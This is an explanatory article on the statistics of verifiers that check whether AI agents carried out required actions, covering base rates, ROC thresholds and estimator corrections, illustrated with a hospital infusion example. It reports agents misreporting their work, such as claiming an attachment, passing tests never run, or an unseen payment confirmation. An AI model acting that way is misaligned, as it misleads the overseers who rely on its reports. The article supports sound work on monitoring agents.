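# Error rates and base-rate effects in classifiers that verify whether AI agents performed required actions

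## What a verifier of required actions decides and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or issue a refund. Organisations often require the agent to take certain steps, such as confirming a customer's eligibility before refunding money or running the tests before declaring a software repair finished. Such a step is a *required action*, and an *omission* is a required action that was due but that the agent did not carry out. A *verifier* is any rule, model or detector that examines the evidence of a run and decides whether the action took place. It returns either an alarm ("omitted") or a pass ("performed"), and either verdict can be wrong.

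*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of three agents on twelve routine tasks by researchers at the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. In one task, an agent had to send a new employee a welcome email with the employee handbook attached. At step 11, the agent reasoned that it could not read the handbook's .docx format and therefore could not attach the file. At step 13, it sent the email anyway, with a sentence presenting the handbook as an attachment, but the tool call that sent the email contained no attachment. An LLM judge (a large language model prompted to give a verdict on another model's work) read the whole record and marked the criterion as unmet.

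That verdict was right and fairly easy to reach, because the instruction was explicit and a single call contradicted it. In other cases, a verifier must decide separately whether the duty applied in the run, whether the agent carried out the action, and whether it did so properly, questions that can be answered together in the handbook case. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. In one case, an agent took twelve actions and reported that all tests passed, but every command it executed was a text search over the test files, and no test ran. In *AgentLens* (2026), a collection of reviews of coding agents, at least 10 of 32 reviews found verification failures, including agents that ran narrower checks than the instructions asked for.

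An invented example illustrates the three questions. An agent that manages infusions on a hospital ward must compare the planned dose with the patient's limit before each delivery. The duty arises whenever a delivery is about to start, and the agent fulfills it by calling a dose-limit tool. A proper check names the right patient and dose and returns a result before the pump starts. Whoever evaluates the verifier has to decide beforehand how to count improper checks. A sensible rule counts a check as performed only if it could have stopped that delivery, so a comparison made after the pump has started is an omission.

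### When a missing call is not an omission

A dose check may be missing from the log because the physician cancelled the infusion and no check was required. Several evaluations include cases like this, where not making a call is correct or at least not the agent's fault.

An action may be required only in some cases. In one scenario from the Korean institute, an agent reads new customer entries and posts requests to two partner firms, but only for customers with VIP status, so the correct run for any other customer contains no post. A policy may also forbid the action. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a safety benchmark for agents in long interactions. It counts a refusal as correct if the policy prohibits the action and as an over-refusal if the policy permits it, so two runs that look the same in the log can need opposite labels.

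Users also change their minds. In a flight-booking run that Baek and colleagues report, the simulated user (a second language model playing the customer) told the agent that it would make the booking itself. The researchers treat this as a fault in the simulation. In a real deployment, it would be an ordinary change of plan, and the agent would no longer be required to make the booking.

Runs in which a tool fails are harder to label. Asif and colleagues use a separate outcome, "indeterminate", when a tool or environment failure leaves a run without a conclusive result. For the infusion agent, the label should depend on what the agent did next. When the dose-limit service was down, the missing comparison is excused if the agent held the delivery, but it is an omission if the agent started the pump anyway. Evaluations of forbidden actions can use a simpler rule. *ScopeBench* (2026), which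 tests whether agents stay within an authorised scope, counts a call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. That rule works because the attempt itself is wrong, whereas a dose check that returns an error has not compared the dose with the limit.

Baek and colleagues label excused cases "NA" and leave them out of their safety percentages. They also report how common the label was, because an agent that breaks down early can look safe on the few criteria that remain. The share ranged from 0% to 19.1%, depending on the agent and the test set-up. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents that should resume a suspended action. An agent that never had the opportunity to resume does not fail, and rates computed over different sets of opportunities are not comparable.

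Even with such a rule, people and models disagree about where it applies. One agent in the institutes' study had to summarise GitLab issues and redact the sensitive data in them, but it opened only the titles and other metadata. The LLM judge decided that the data had been handled safely because the agent had never accessed it, while the human annotator chose "NA" because the run had not tested redaction.

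All this has to be settled before any error rate means anything, because the evaluator's labels can change the published figures even when the verifier stays the same. If the evaluator labels excused cases as omissions, a verifier that correctly lets them pass appears to miss omissions. If the evaluator labels them as performed, a verifier that raises an alarm at every absent call has its alarms on those cases counted as false.

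### What a verifier can read

The weakest evidence is the agent's own claim. In another booking run from Baek and colleagues, the agent clicked a payment button, did not look at the resulting page, and claimed to see a dialog confirming the payment, although the browser still showed the payment form. The agent then created two calendar events with the flights marked as confirmed, so a verifier that checked only the calendar would have found evidence of a payment nobody had observed.

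An agent's final reply can be accurate and still carry no information about whether the agent performed the required action. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-service desk where an agent can refund the correct amount without doing the eligibility check that the procedure requires. The customer then receives the same reply, word for word, as after a proper refund.

The final state of the database or device after a run shows whether a refund exists or an email left the outbox, but often not whether a check came first. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that was required to use a calculator tool but did the sum in its own text. If the final state is correct, an outcome-based score counts such a run as a success. *SCOUT* (2026) instructs its judge that a lack of proof that the agent acted is not proof of failure, and that a task counts as done if the final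 state meets the requirement, whoever brought it about. This standard is reasonable for a request to tidy a folder but wrong for a dose check, because a patient who received a safe dose may have received it without the check.

That leaves the trajectory (the ordered record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results) and the receipts that tools produce, such as an entry in the dose-limit service's own log. They show most directly whether the agent acted, provided they reach the verifier intact. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a pipeline in which a program converted recorded runs into text for LLM judges. The program copied the message text but dropped every structured tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged were blank. The files still matched their recorded hashes (digital fingerprints that reveal later changes), and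 two separately written software checkers passed them.

The judges in that study had to decide whether a step was wrong, which is a broader question than whether it omitted a required action. On blank steps, one judge mostly abstained, while another flagged 22 of 27 that the benchmark labels as correct. After Xia and colleagues restored the calls, the second judge flagged 7 of 30 correct steps, down from 23, in records that ended at the step being judged. A verifier of required actions faces the same problem, because it cannot distinguish a call that the software lost from one that the agent never made. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) partly addresses this by giving the judge tools to query the recording. It instructs the judge to use them where the agent's account lacks detail and to infer nothing from what the agent leaves out.

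### Code rules, LLM judges and anomaly detectors

Verifiers fall into three types. A code rule checks the record for a pattern written by a programmer, such as "no pump start without an earlier limit check for the same patient and dose". It can run after the agent has acted, like the eight-rule checker in Mohammadi's study, or it can run before a tool call and block it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) blocks calls in simulated airline and retail service, where the most common reason for blocking was missing verification or consent.

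LLM judges take instructions and evidence in ordinary language, so they can assess things that are hard to code, such as whether a customer's message amounted to consent. They are not sharply distinct from code rules, because a judge can also be given a formal specification. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gives its judge a graph of the expected tool calls, showing which calls must finish before each one may start, and lists a missing required call among the failure types.

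An anomaly detector is a statistical model that scores how unusual or suspicious a run looks. Strictly, the term covers only models trained on normal runs, but here it also includes classifiers trained on labelled failures. For example, the classifiers in Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) use word patterns or the sequence of calls to find runs where the agent claims success but the state of the system contradicts it. Anomaly detectors, like many LLM judges, produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a run is flagged.

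### The two errors and their names

Once every due action has a label, each verdict falls into one of four cells in a table of verdicts against labels. Excused cases are left out of this table, so any alarms on them need to be counted separately.

| | Verifier raises an alarm | Verifier gives a pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent omitted the dose check** | caught omission (true positive, TP) | missed omission (false negative, FN) |
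| **Agent performed the dose check** | false alarm (false positive, FP) | correct pass (true negative, TN) |

"Positive" here means "omitted", because the verifier looks for omissions. Much of the literature treats "performed" or "correct" as positive, which swaps "positive" and "negative" in the names, as the last column shows.

| Measure | In words | Formula | Name where "correct" is positive |
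|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of due checks that the agent omitted | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | one minus the accuracy |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of omissions that raise an alarm | TP / (TP + FN) | specificity |
| Miss rate | share of omissions that get a pass | FN / (TP + FN) | false-positive rate |
| Specificity | share of performed checks that get a pass | TN / (TN + FP) | sensitivity |
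| False-alarm rate | share of performed checks that raise an alarm | FP / (TN + FP) | false-negative rate |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | share of alarms that are real omissions | TP / (TP + FP) | negative predictive value |
| Negative predictive value | share of passes where the agent did perform the check | TN / (TN + FN) | positive predictive value |

Sensitivity and specificity have to be reported together, because a verifier that raises an alarm at every dose has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row of the four-cell table, whereas the predictive values use both rows and so change with the base rate.

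*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports counts for a verifier that examined 229 finished retail episodes. It rejected 83 of the 137 invalid episodes and 16 of the 92 correct ones. With invalid episodes as the positive case, sensitivity was 61% and the false-alarm rate was 17%. Of the 99 rejections, 84% were justified, but only 58% of the 130 acceptances were. The verifier accepted 54 invalid episodes, but the paper reports 48 "false passes" because in the other six the agent had not claimed to be finished.

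*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines sensitivity as the probability that a judge accepts a correct response, which is specificity in the terms used here. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers that supply rewards for training models, a false positive is a reward for an incorrect response. In the ward example, this is a missed omission, the dangerous error, which a reader could mistake for a false alarm. Mohammadi treats the faulty run as positive, and *E-valuator* (2025) defines a false alarm as a successful run flagged as unsuccessful, so both match the usage here.

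Abstentions don't fit in any cell of the confusion matrix. An evaluator can exclude them and report how many there were, or count each abstention on a real omission as a miss, which gives the worst-case sensitivity.

### Units of counting and the quality of the labels

An error rate also needs a unit, such as the individual check or the whole run. On a tenth of the Singapore institute's runs, Baek and colleagues found that the LLM judge and human reviewers agreed on 99.3% of individual criteria but on only 91.7% of whole trajectories. Three disagreements among 408 criteria account for the gap if each fell in a different run. If an infusion run contains 20 doses and the verifier wrongly flags 1% of performed checks, independently of one another, about 18% of runs without any omission will still contain a false alarm. A ward with 50 such runs a day would have about ten false alarms. Counting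 by run can also make a verifier look more accurate than it is, because an alarm on the wrong dose makes the run appear to be a correct detection even if the verifier passed the dose that went unchecked.

All of these figures depend on labels that the evaluator takes as true. Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human judgement as the ground truth and assume that any disagreement has been resolved. But human labels do contain errors. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 web-agent runs that annotators for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them to be failures. (The paper calls this a false-positive rate of 0.27, but the denominator is the runs labelled successful, so in the terms above it is one minus a predictive value.) Automatic labels can err in the opposite direction. *AgentRewardBench* found that rule-based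 scoring rejected many runs that experts considered valid. Advani used text patterns to label whether an agent had claimed success in a failed run, and human reviewers agreed with the resulting labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

The list of required actions may be mistaken. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a procedure for repairing such lists. The procedure removes any listed tool that no model called in any run. If some models did call the tool, the reviewer considers whether the agent could have obtained the same information another way. This removes requirements that the benchmark's designers mistakenly included, but it would also remove a real duty that every agent neglects, such as a dose check that no model ever performed.

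Mohammadi avoids the problem by starting from correct scripted runs and inserting one known fault into each copy, which makes the labels exact. Labels for records from live deployments lack that certainty, and small labelling errors distort the results most when omissions are rare. If an agent omitted 10 of 1,000 due dose checks and labellers wrongly marked 1% of the performed checks as omitted, the labels would show about 20 omissions, half of them false. A verifier that made no mistakes would then have a measured sensitivity of about 50%.

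## How base rates and thresholds change what an alarm means

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a verifier behaves on cases whose true label is known. A nurse who receives an alarm about a skipped dose check needs to know how likely it is, given the alarm, that the agent really skipped the check. That probability depends so strongly on the base rate that the same verifier can produce mostly real alarms on one ward and mostly false ones on another.

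### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose the infusion agent completes 10,000 runs, each with one delivery and therefore one due dose check, and the verifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. If the agent omits the check in 1% of runs, there are 100 omissions. The verifier catches 95 of them and passes 5. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 runs, which makes 495 false alarms. The ward receives 590 alarms, and only 95 of them (16%) are real. It also receives 9,410 passes, and only 5 of them are for runs where the agent omitted the check.

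Replacing the counts with rates gives the general formulas, which are both forms of Bayes' rule:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) / (specificity × (1 − base rate) + miss rate × base rate)

The table applies them to the same verifier at four base rates. The counts are averages, so some are fractions.

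| Base rate | Omissions in 10,000 runs | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 400 | 83% | 98.7% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 25 | 475 | 50% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 499.5 | 2% | 99.995% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because the agent performs the check in most runs at each of these base rates. The number of caught omissions falls by a factor of 200.

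The same calculation is quicker in odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a base rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The other ingredient is the positive likelihood ratio, which Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. It measures how much more often an alarm occurs on omitted checks than on performed ones. For this verifier it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication:

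Odds of an omission after an alarm = odds before the alarm × positive likelihood ratio

At a 1% base rate, the odds of an omission after an alarm are 19 to 99, a probability of 19 in 118, or again 16%. For a pass, the multiplier is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is 1/19 here. The odds of an omission after a pass are therefore 1 to 1,881, matching the 5 missed omissions in 9,410 passes.

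For at least half of a verifier's alarms to be real, the odds form requires a likelihood ratio of at least 99 at a 1% base rate and at least 999 at 0.1%. Sensitivity cannot exceed 1, so a verifier can reach such ratios only with a very low false-alarm rate. As a rule of thumb, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate is below the base rate.

### Axelsson's argument about rare intrusions

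Security engineers faced the same problem in intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Its hypothetical example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 log records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an intrusion.

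Under these assumptions, even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms drops to 58%. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which would look excellent in most test reports, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson therefore recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless records that could have set off an alarm.

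He then compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature-based detectors, which look for traces of known attacks, came close to meeting the requirement, but he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks.

Axelsson had no measured base rate, so he assumed one, and he treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect. Even with ten times as many intrusions as he assumed, the detector would still need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000, so the exact base rate matters less than it might seem. Later work accepted the problem and looked for ways to manage it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

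Failures by AI agents can be far more common than the intrusions Axelsson considered, and their frequency depends heavily on the task. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of predicting safety violations during agents' runs, found violations in 2 of 67 code-debugging runs (3%) and 4 of 90 system-administration runs (4%), but in 80 of 100 data-handling runs and in all 100 runs that combined research with communication. It also tested an LLM judge that saw no earlier context, which detected 52.6% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. If the judge had the same error rates in every type of task, an alarm would raise the probability of a violation from 3% to 4% in code debugging and from 80% to 85% in data handling. Most data-handling alarms would then be correct, but almost entirely because violations are so common in those runs.

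*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) works through the arithmetic for a monitor of tool-using agents. The monitor uses the agent model's internal activations, tool errors and the text of the run to measure how far a run departs from known successful runs. It is meant to detect runs that failed without an error message, mostly because the agent stopped too early. This category is broader than skipped required actions. In the test data, 144 of 165 runs had failed. With a threshold that flagged about 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 63% of failures, and 98% of its alarms were right.

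That 98% is high largely because most of the test runs failed. A monitor that flagged every run would have been right 87% of the time. With the same error rates, only 25% of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. A stricter threshold that flagged about 5% of successful runs would raise these figures to 38% and 10%, and the monitor would then catch 58% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif calculated these shares of real alarms with Bayes' rule and did not observe them. The false-alarm rates they used are also rough, because the test data contained only 21 successful runs. The published rates correspond to two false alarms at the looser threshold and one at the stricter.

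### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides these differences. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* writes it as a weighted average:

Accuracy = sensitivity × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)

At a 1% base rate, specificity has 99% of the weight in overall accuracy, so a verifier that passes every run is 99% accurate but catches no omissions. The verifier in the table catches 95 of 100 omissions but is only 95% accurate, so choosing by accuracy would favor the verifier that catches none. Because its sensitivity and specificity are equal, the table's verifier is 95% accurate at all four base rates, even though the share of its alarms that are real falls from 83% to 2% as omissions become rarer.

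Where failures are common, a verifier can have high accuracy even if it raises too many alarms. Naagarajan and Streif had a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters score 660 runs, 596 failures and 64 successes, from 0 to 100 for likelihood of failure. The model gave 100 to 640 runs, including all 64 successes, and 0 to the other 20. It misjudged every success but was still right about 576 runs, an accuracy of 87%.

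Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, warn that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, exposes the verifier that always passes, because that verifier scores 50%. But balanced accuracy leaves out the base rate, so the ward cannot use it to work out how many of its alarms will be real.

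The negative predictive value can mislead in the same way as accuracy. At a 1% base rate, 99% of passes are correct even if the verifier never raises an alarm. Comparing how likely an omission is before and after a pass is more useful. For the verifier in the table, the likelihood falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A verifier that produces a score raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also loses some real ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the verifier's sensitivity, on the vertical axis, against its false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, for every threshold. The verifier never raises an alarm at the bottom left of the graph and always raises one at the top right. A verifier that guesses at random lies on the diagonal between these corners.

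The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen omission scores higher than a randomly chosen performed check. Neither the curve nor its area depends on the proportion of omissions in the test data, as long as the kinds of cases stay the same. A classifier with an AUROC close to 1 can therefore still produce mostly false alarms when omissions are rare.

The curve can also show whether a change to a verifier is an improvement. Axelsson points out that an operator can reach any point on the straight line between two settings by choosing between them at random for each case. A new version that falls below such a line does worse than this random choice. This seems to have happened in *SafetyDrift* when the judge received a three-step window of context. Detection rose from 52.6% to 57.9%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 38.2% to 47.1%. Someone who kept the original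 judge and also flagged a random 14% of all cases would have had the same false-alarm rate and a detection rate of about 59%. The difference is small and may be chance, but the added context gave no visible benefit.

Comparing two settings of one verifier shows how changing the threshold affects results on the ward. The lenient setting has the sensitivity and specificity used so far, both 0.95. The strict setting has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995.

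| Base rate | Setting | Missed omissions in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | lenient | 5 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | strict | 20 | about 50 | 62% |
| 20% | lenient | 100 | 400 | 83% |
| 20% | strict | 400 | 40 | 98% |

At a 1% base rate, the strict setting avoids about 445 false alarms but misses 15 more omissions, or roughly 30 false alarms avoided per extra miss. At 20%, it avoids 360 false alarms but misses 300 more omissions, or only 1.2 false alarms avoided per extra miss. If the ward considers a missed omission ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should use the strict setting at the 1% base rate and the lenient one at 20%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, which draws its lessons from tuberculosis testing, likewise recommends that testing policies address each context separately, because the base rate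 determines how many cases a test misses and how many healthy people receive treatment.

### Finding the threshold from the costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule for such choices. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the agent omitted the check. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed omission. An alarm turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. A pass has an expected cost of p × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

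Raise an alarm when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the verifier should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an omission exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Many of these alarms will be false, but the ward is still better off with them. Elkan makes the same point about a bank, which can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

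The rule works only if both costs use the same baseline. Elkan found this error in the cost table of a well-known dataset on German loan applicants. The table assigned a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of cash after either refusal. On the ward, a nurse might spend ten minutes on every alarm, real or false. If F is the cost of those ten minutes, M must be the harm from an undetected omission minus F, because the nurse would have spent the same ten minutes on a real alarm.

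The harm from a mistake can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment. Similarly, missing a check on a strong opioid is worse than missing one on a bag of saline, so the verifier should raise an alarm for the opioid at a lower probability of a missed check.

The base rate enters through p. In odds form, p depends on the base rate and on the likelihood ratio of the exact score, which is how much more often omitted checks receive that score than performed ones. Substituting this into the cost rule gives the likelihood ratio that a score needs before it justifies an alarm:

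Required likelihood ratio = (F / M) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio required for an alarm is 0.4 at a 20% base rate and 9.9 at 1%. A score's likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. The line between the lenient and strict settings has a slope of about 3.3, which is between 0.4 and 9.9, so one setting is better at the 20% base rate and the other is better at 1%.

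Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that base rates and the harm from each type of error affect the best classifier only through one combined ratio. Reducing the odds of an omission to a tenth therefore moves the best threshold exactly as far as reducing the harm from a miss to a tenth.

*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) uses an antibody test as an example. With equal costs and a base rate of 10%, the required likelihood ratio rises from 1 in the comparison case to 9, and the best cutoff nearly triples to 526 antibody units. At this cutoff, the expected cost per person is 39% lower than at the Youden cutoff, which ignores the base rate because it maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

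This all assumes that someone can convert the verifier's score into a probability that is right for the ward. Developers often train classifiers on data with about as many failures as successes, which makes the probabilities too high where failures are rare. Elkan shows that they can be corrected by converting the probability into odds, dividing by the odds of a failure in the training data, and multiplying by the odds of a failure in the new setting. A 95% probability of failure from a classifier trained on balanced data becomes 16% at a 1% base rate.

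The correction works only if the original probabilities were accurate for the training data. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme but still rank cases correctly, so the developer can choose the threshold by experiment. Flores and colleagues add that, for a single decision, the probabilities need to be accurate only around the cutoff. It is enough for each case's true probability to fall on the same side of the cutoff as its estimated probability.

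Some scores do not even rank failed runs above successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif also recorded the probability that the Mistral model assigned to the answer "failed". The average was 95.5% for successful runs and 93.7% for failed ones, and the AUROC was 0.43, so a different threshold would not have made that judge useful.

### Several required actions in one run

The examples so far have had one due check per run. If a run has n due checks and the verifier's false alarms are independent of each other, the chance that a faultless run raises at least one alarm is:

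1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)ⁿ

With 20 checks and a 1% false-alarm rate on each, 18% of faultless runs would raise an alarm, as mentioned earlier. At the lenient setting's 5% rate, 64% would. To keep the share of faultless runs that raise an alarm at 1%, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% on each check.

Omissions accumulate in the same way. If the agent omits each of 20 checks independently with 1% probability, 18% of runs contain an omission. With the lenient setting, 70% of runs would raise at least one alarm, and about 25% of those runs would contain an omission, although only 16% of individual alarms would be real. Predictive values therefore also depend on whether they are calculated per run or per alarm.

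Errors within a run are often correlated. For example, a log converter that drops every tool call, like the one Xia and colleagues examined, would make all 20 checks in a run look missing to the verifier. At a 1% false-alarm rate per check, a faultless run of 20 checks produces 0.2 false alarms on average, whether or not errors are correlated, but correlation changes how many runs contain a false alarm. If the verifier always flags either all 20 checks or none, only 1% of faultless runs raise an alarm. With independent errors, 18% do, which is close to the maximum of 20% reached when no two false alarms fall in the same run.

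Correlation between misses is harmful. Suppose the agent skips three checks in one run and the verifier misses 5% of omissions. If the misses are independent, the chance that the verifier misses all three is about 1 in 8,000. If they share a cause that affects the whole run, such as an unfamiliar log format, the chance can be as high as 1 in 20.

Correlation also limits the value of a second verifier. Two independent alarms on the same check, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, would multiply the odds by 361 and raise the probability of an omission from 1% to 78%. If the second verifier is always wrong on the same cases as the first, its alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 16%. Two LLM judges that read the same incomplete record may well come close to this.

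### When the error rates change with the base rate

Every calculation above keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changes. Medical textbooks usually do the same. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the two measures as stable for practical purposes, though it notes that they can vary with features of the study and the population. Elkan gives a precise statement of the assumption, in which only the proportions of positive and negative cases may change and the cases within each group must look the same as before.

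In *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013) used 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests to examine the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. In 8 of them (35%), sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity showed no systematic pattern. If verifiers of agents behaved the same way, specificity would be higher for rare omissions, so alarms on them would be somewhat more trustworthy than the fixed-rate table indicates. This is far from certain, because the variation depends on which cases are hard to classify, and those may be different for agents.

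Usher-Smith and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simulation. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous quantity such as blood glucose, and the test measures this quantity with some error, so most mistakes involve people close to the cutoff. When the whole population shifts towards healthier values, the disease becomes rarer and those who still have it are mostly borderline cases, so sensitivity falls. Healthy people are now further from the cutoff, so specificity rises. In the simulation, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

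They also give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. A study that compares patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic finds a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%, so at a base rate of 10%, 78% of positive results would be real. A second study tests the general population, which includes many less clear cases, and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. At the same base rate, only 50% of positive results would then be real. Correcting for the base rate alone would not have revealed the test's lower accuracy in the general population.

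The assumption that a verifier's error rates stay the same from one set of cases to another is most plausible when the evidence is nearly binary. A dose-limit call either appears in the tool's own log or does not, so few cases are borderline. Whether a customer's message amounted to consent is a matter of degree, and the verifier's error rates will depend on how many customers answered ambiguously.

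How well a score detects an agent's failures also depends on the kind of failure. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test data, the score based on internal activations had an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they combined two sets of runs and removed those with a tool error, leaving 73 failures that gave no outward sign. Transcript length predicted failure fairly well for an airline agent (AUROC 0.74) but was slightly worse than guessing for a retail agent (0.46).

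These results weaken their projection for rare failures. They calculated the 6% figure by applying error rates from a small model that failed 87% of its runs to an agent that fails 1% of the time. Such an agent would probably be much better, and its remaining failures could be harder to detect. Axelsson describes a similar problem in an evaluation of intrusion detectors for the US defence research agency DARPA. Detection rates dropped sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, while false-alarm rates did not rise. He suspected that false-alarm rates stayed low only because the harmless traffic was the same as in training.

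A change in sensitivity or specificity does not always change what an alarm means. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, distinguish changes that do not affect the likelihood ratios from those that alter them and so distort the probability after a test. On the ward, suppose sensitivity drops from 0.95 to 0.76 and the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.04. The positive likelihood ratio is still 19, so an alarm is just as strong evidence as before that the agent skipped the check. But the negative likelihood ratio rises from about 0.05 to 0.25, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the agent performed it.

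Improving the agent can cause such a change. Suppose the agent omits 500 of 10,000 due checks. In 450 cases it makes no call at all, and the verifier catches 99% of these. In the other 50 it calls the tool with an outdated dose, and the verifier catches 60%. Overall sensitivity is 95%. An engineer then adds a reminder to the agent's instructions that prevents 440 of the missing calls but none of the outdated doses. Of the 60 omissions that remain, 50 involve outdated doses, so overall sensitivity falls to about 67%. Someone who still assumed 95% would expect the verifier to miss 3 omissions, but it would miss about 20. With a constant false-alarm rate of 5%, the total number of alarms would fall only from about 950 to 537, although omissions had fallen by 88%. The ward therefore cannot read its base rate from the number of alarms and has to allow for the verifier's errors when estimating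 it.

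## Estimating how often actions are skipped from imperfect verdicts

The share of runs flagged is a poor estimate of how often the agent skips checks. At a 1% omission rate, the ward's verifier, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, flagged 590 of 10,000 runs (5.9%), almost six times the true rate.

The alarm rate mixes caught omissions with false alarms:

Alarm rate = sensitivity × omission rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − omission rate)

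With this verifier, 5% of runs raise an alarm even if the agent never omits a check, and only 95% do if it omits every one. The alarm rate is therefore too high when omissions are rare and too low when they are common. Lee and colleagues derive the omission rate at which the error changes sign. In the terms used here, it is false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate), which is 50% for the ward's verifier. Their main example is a judge that catches 70% of incorrect responses and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw verdicts overstate the failure rate when the true rate is below 25% and understate it when the true rate is above 25%.

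### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to work backwards from the share of positive results in medical screening. Grouping the terms that contain the omission rate gives:

Alarm rate = false-alarm rate + omission rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

Omission rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

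The denominator, called Youden's J, is the alarm rate on omitted checks minus the alarm rate on performed checks. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags both equally often.

On the ward, the estimate is (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.9, or 1%. In the next table, the alarm rate stays at 5.9% and only the assumed error rates change.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated omission rate |
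|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 2.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.2% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.9% |

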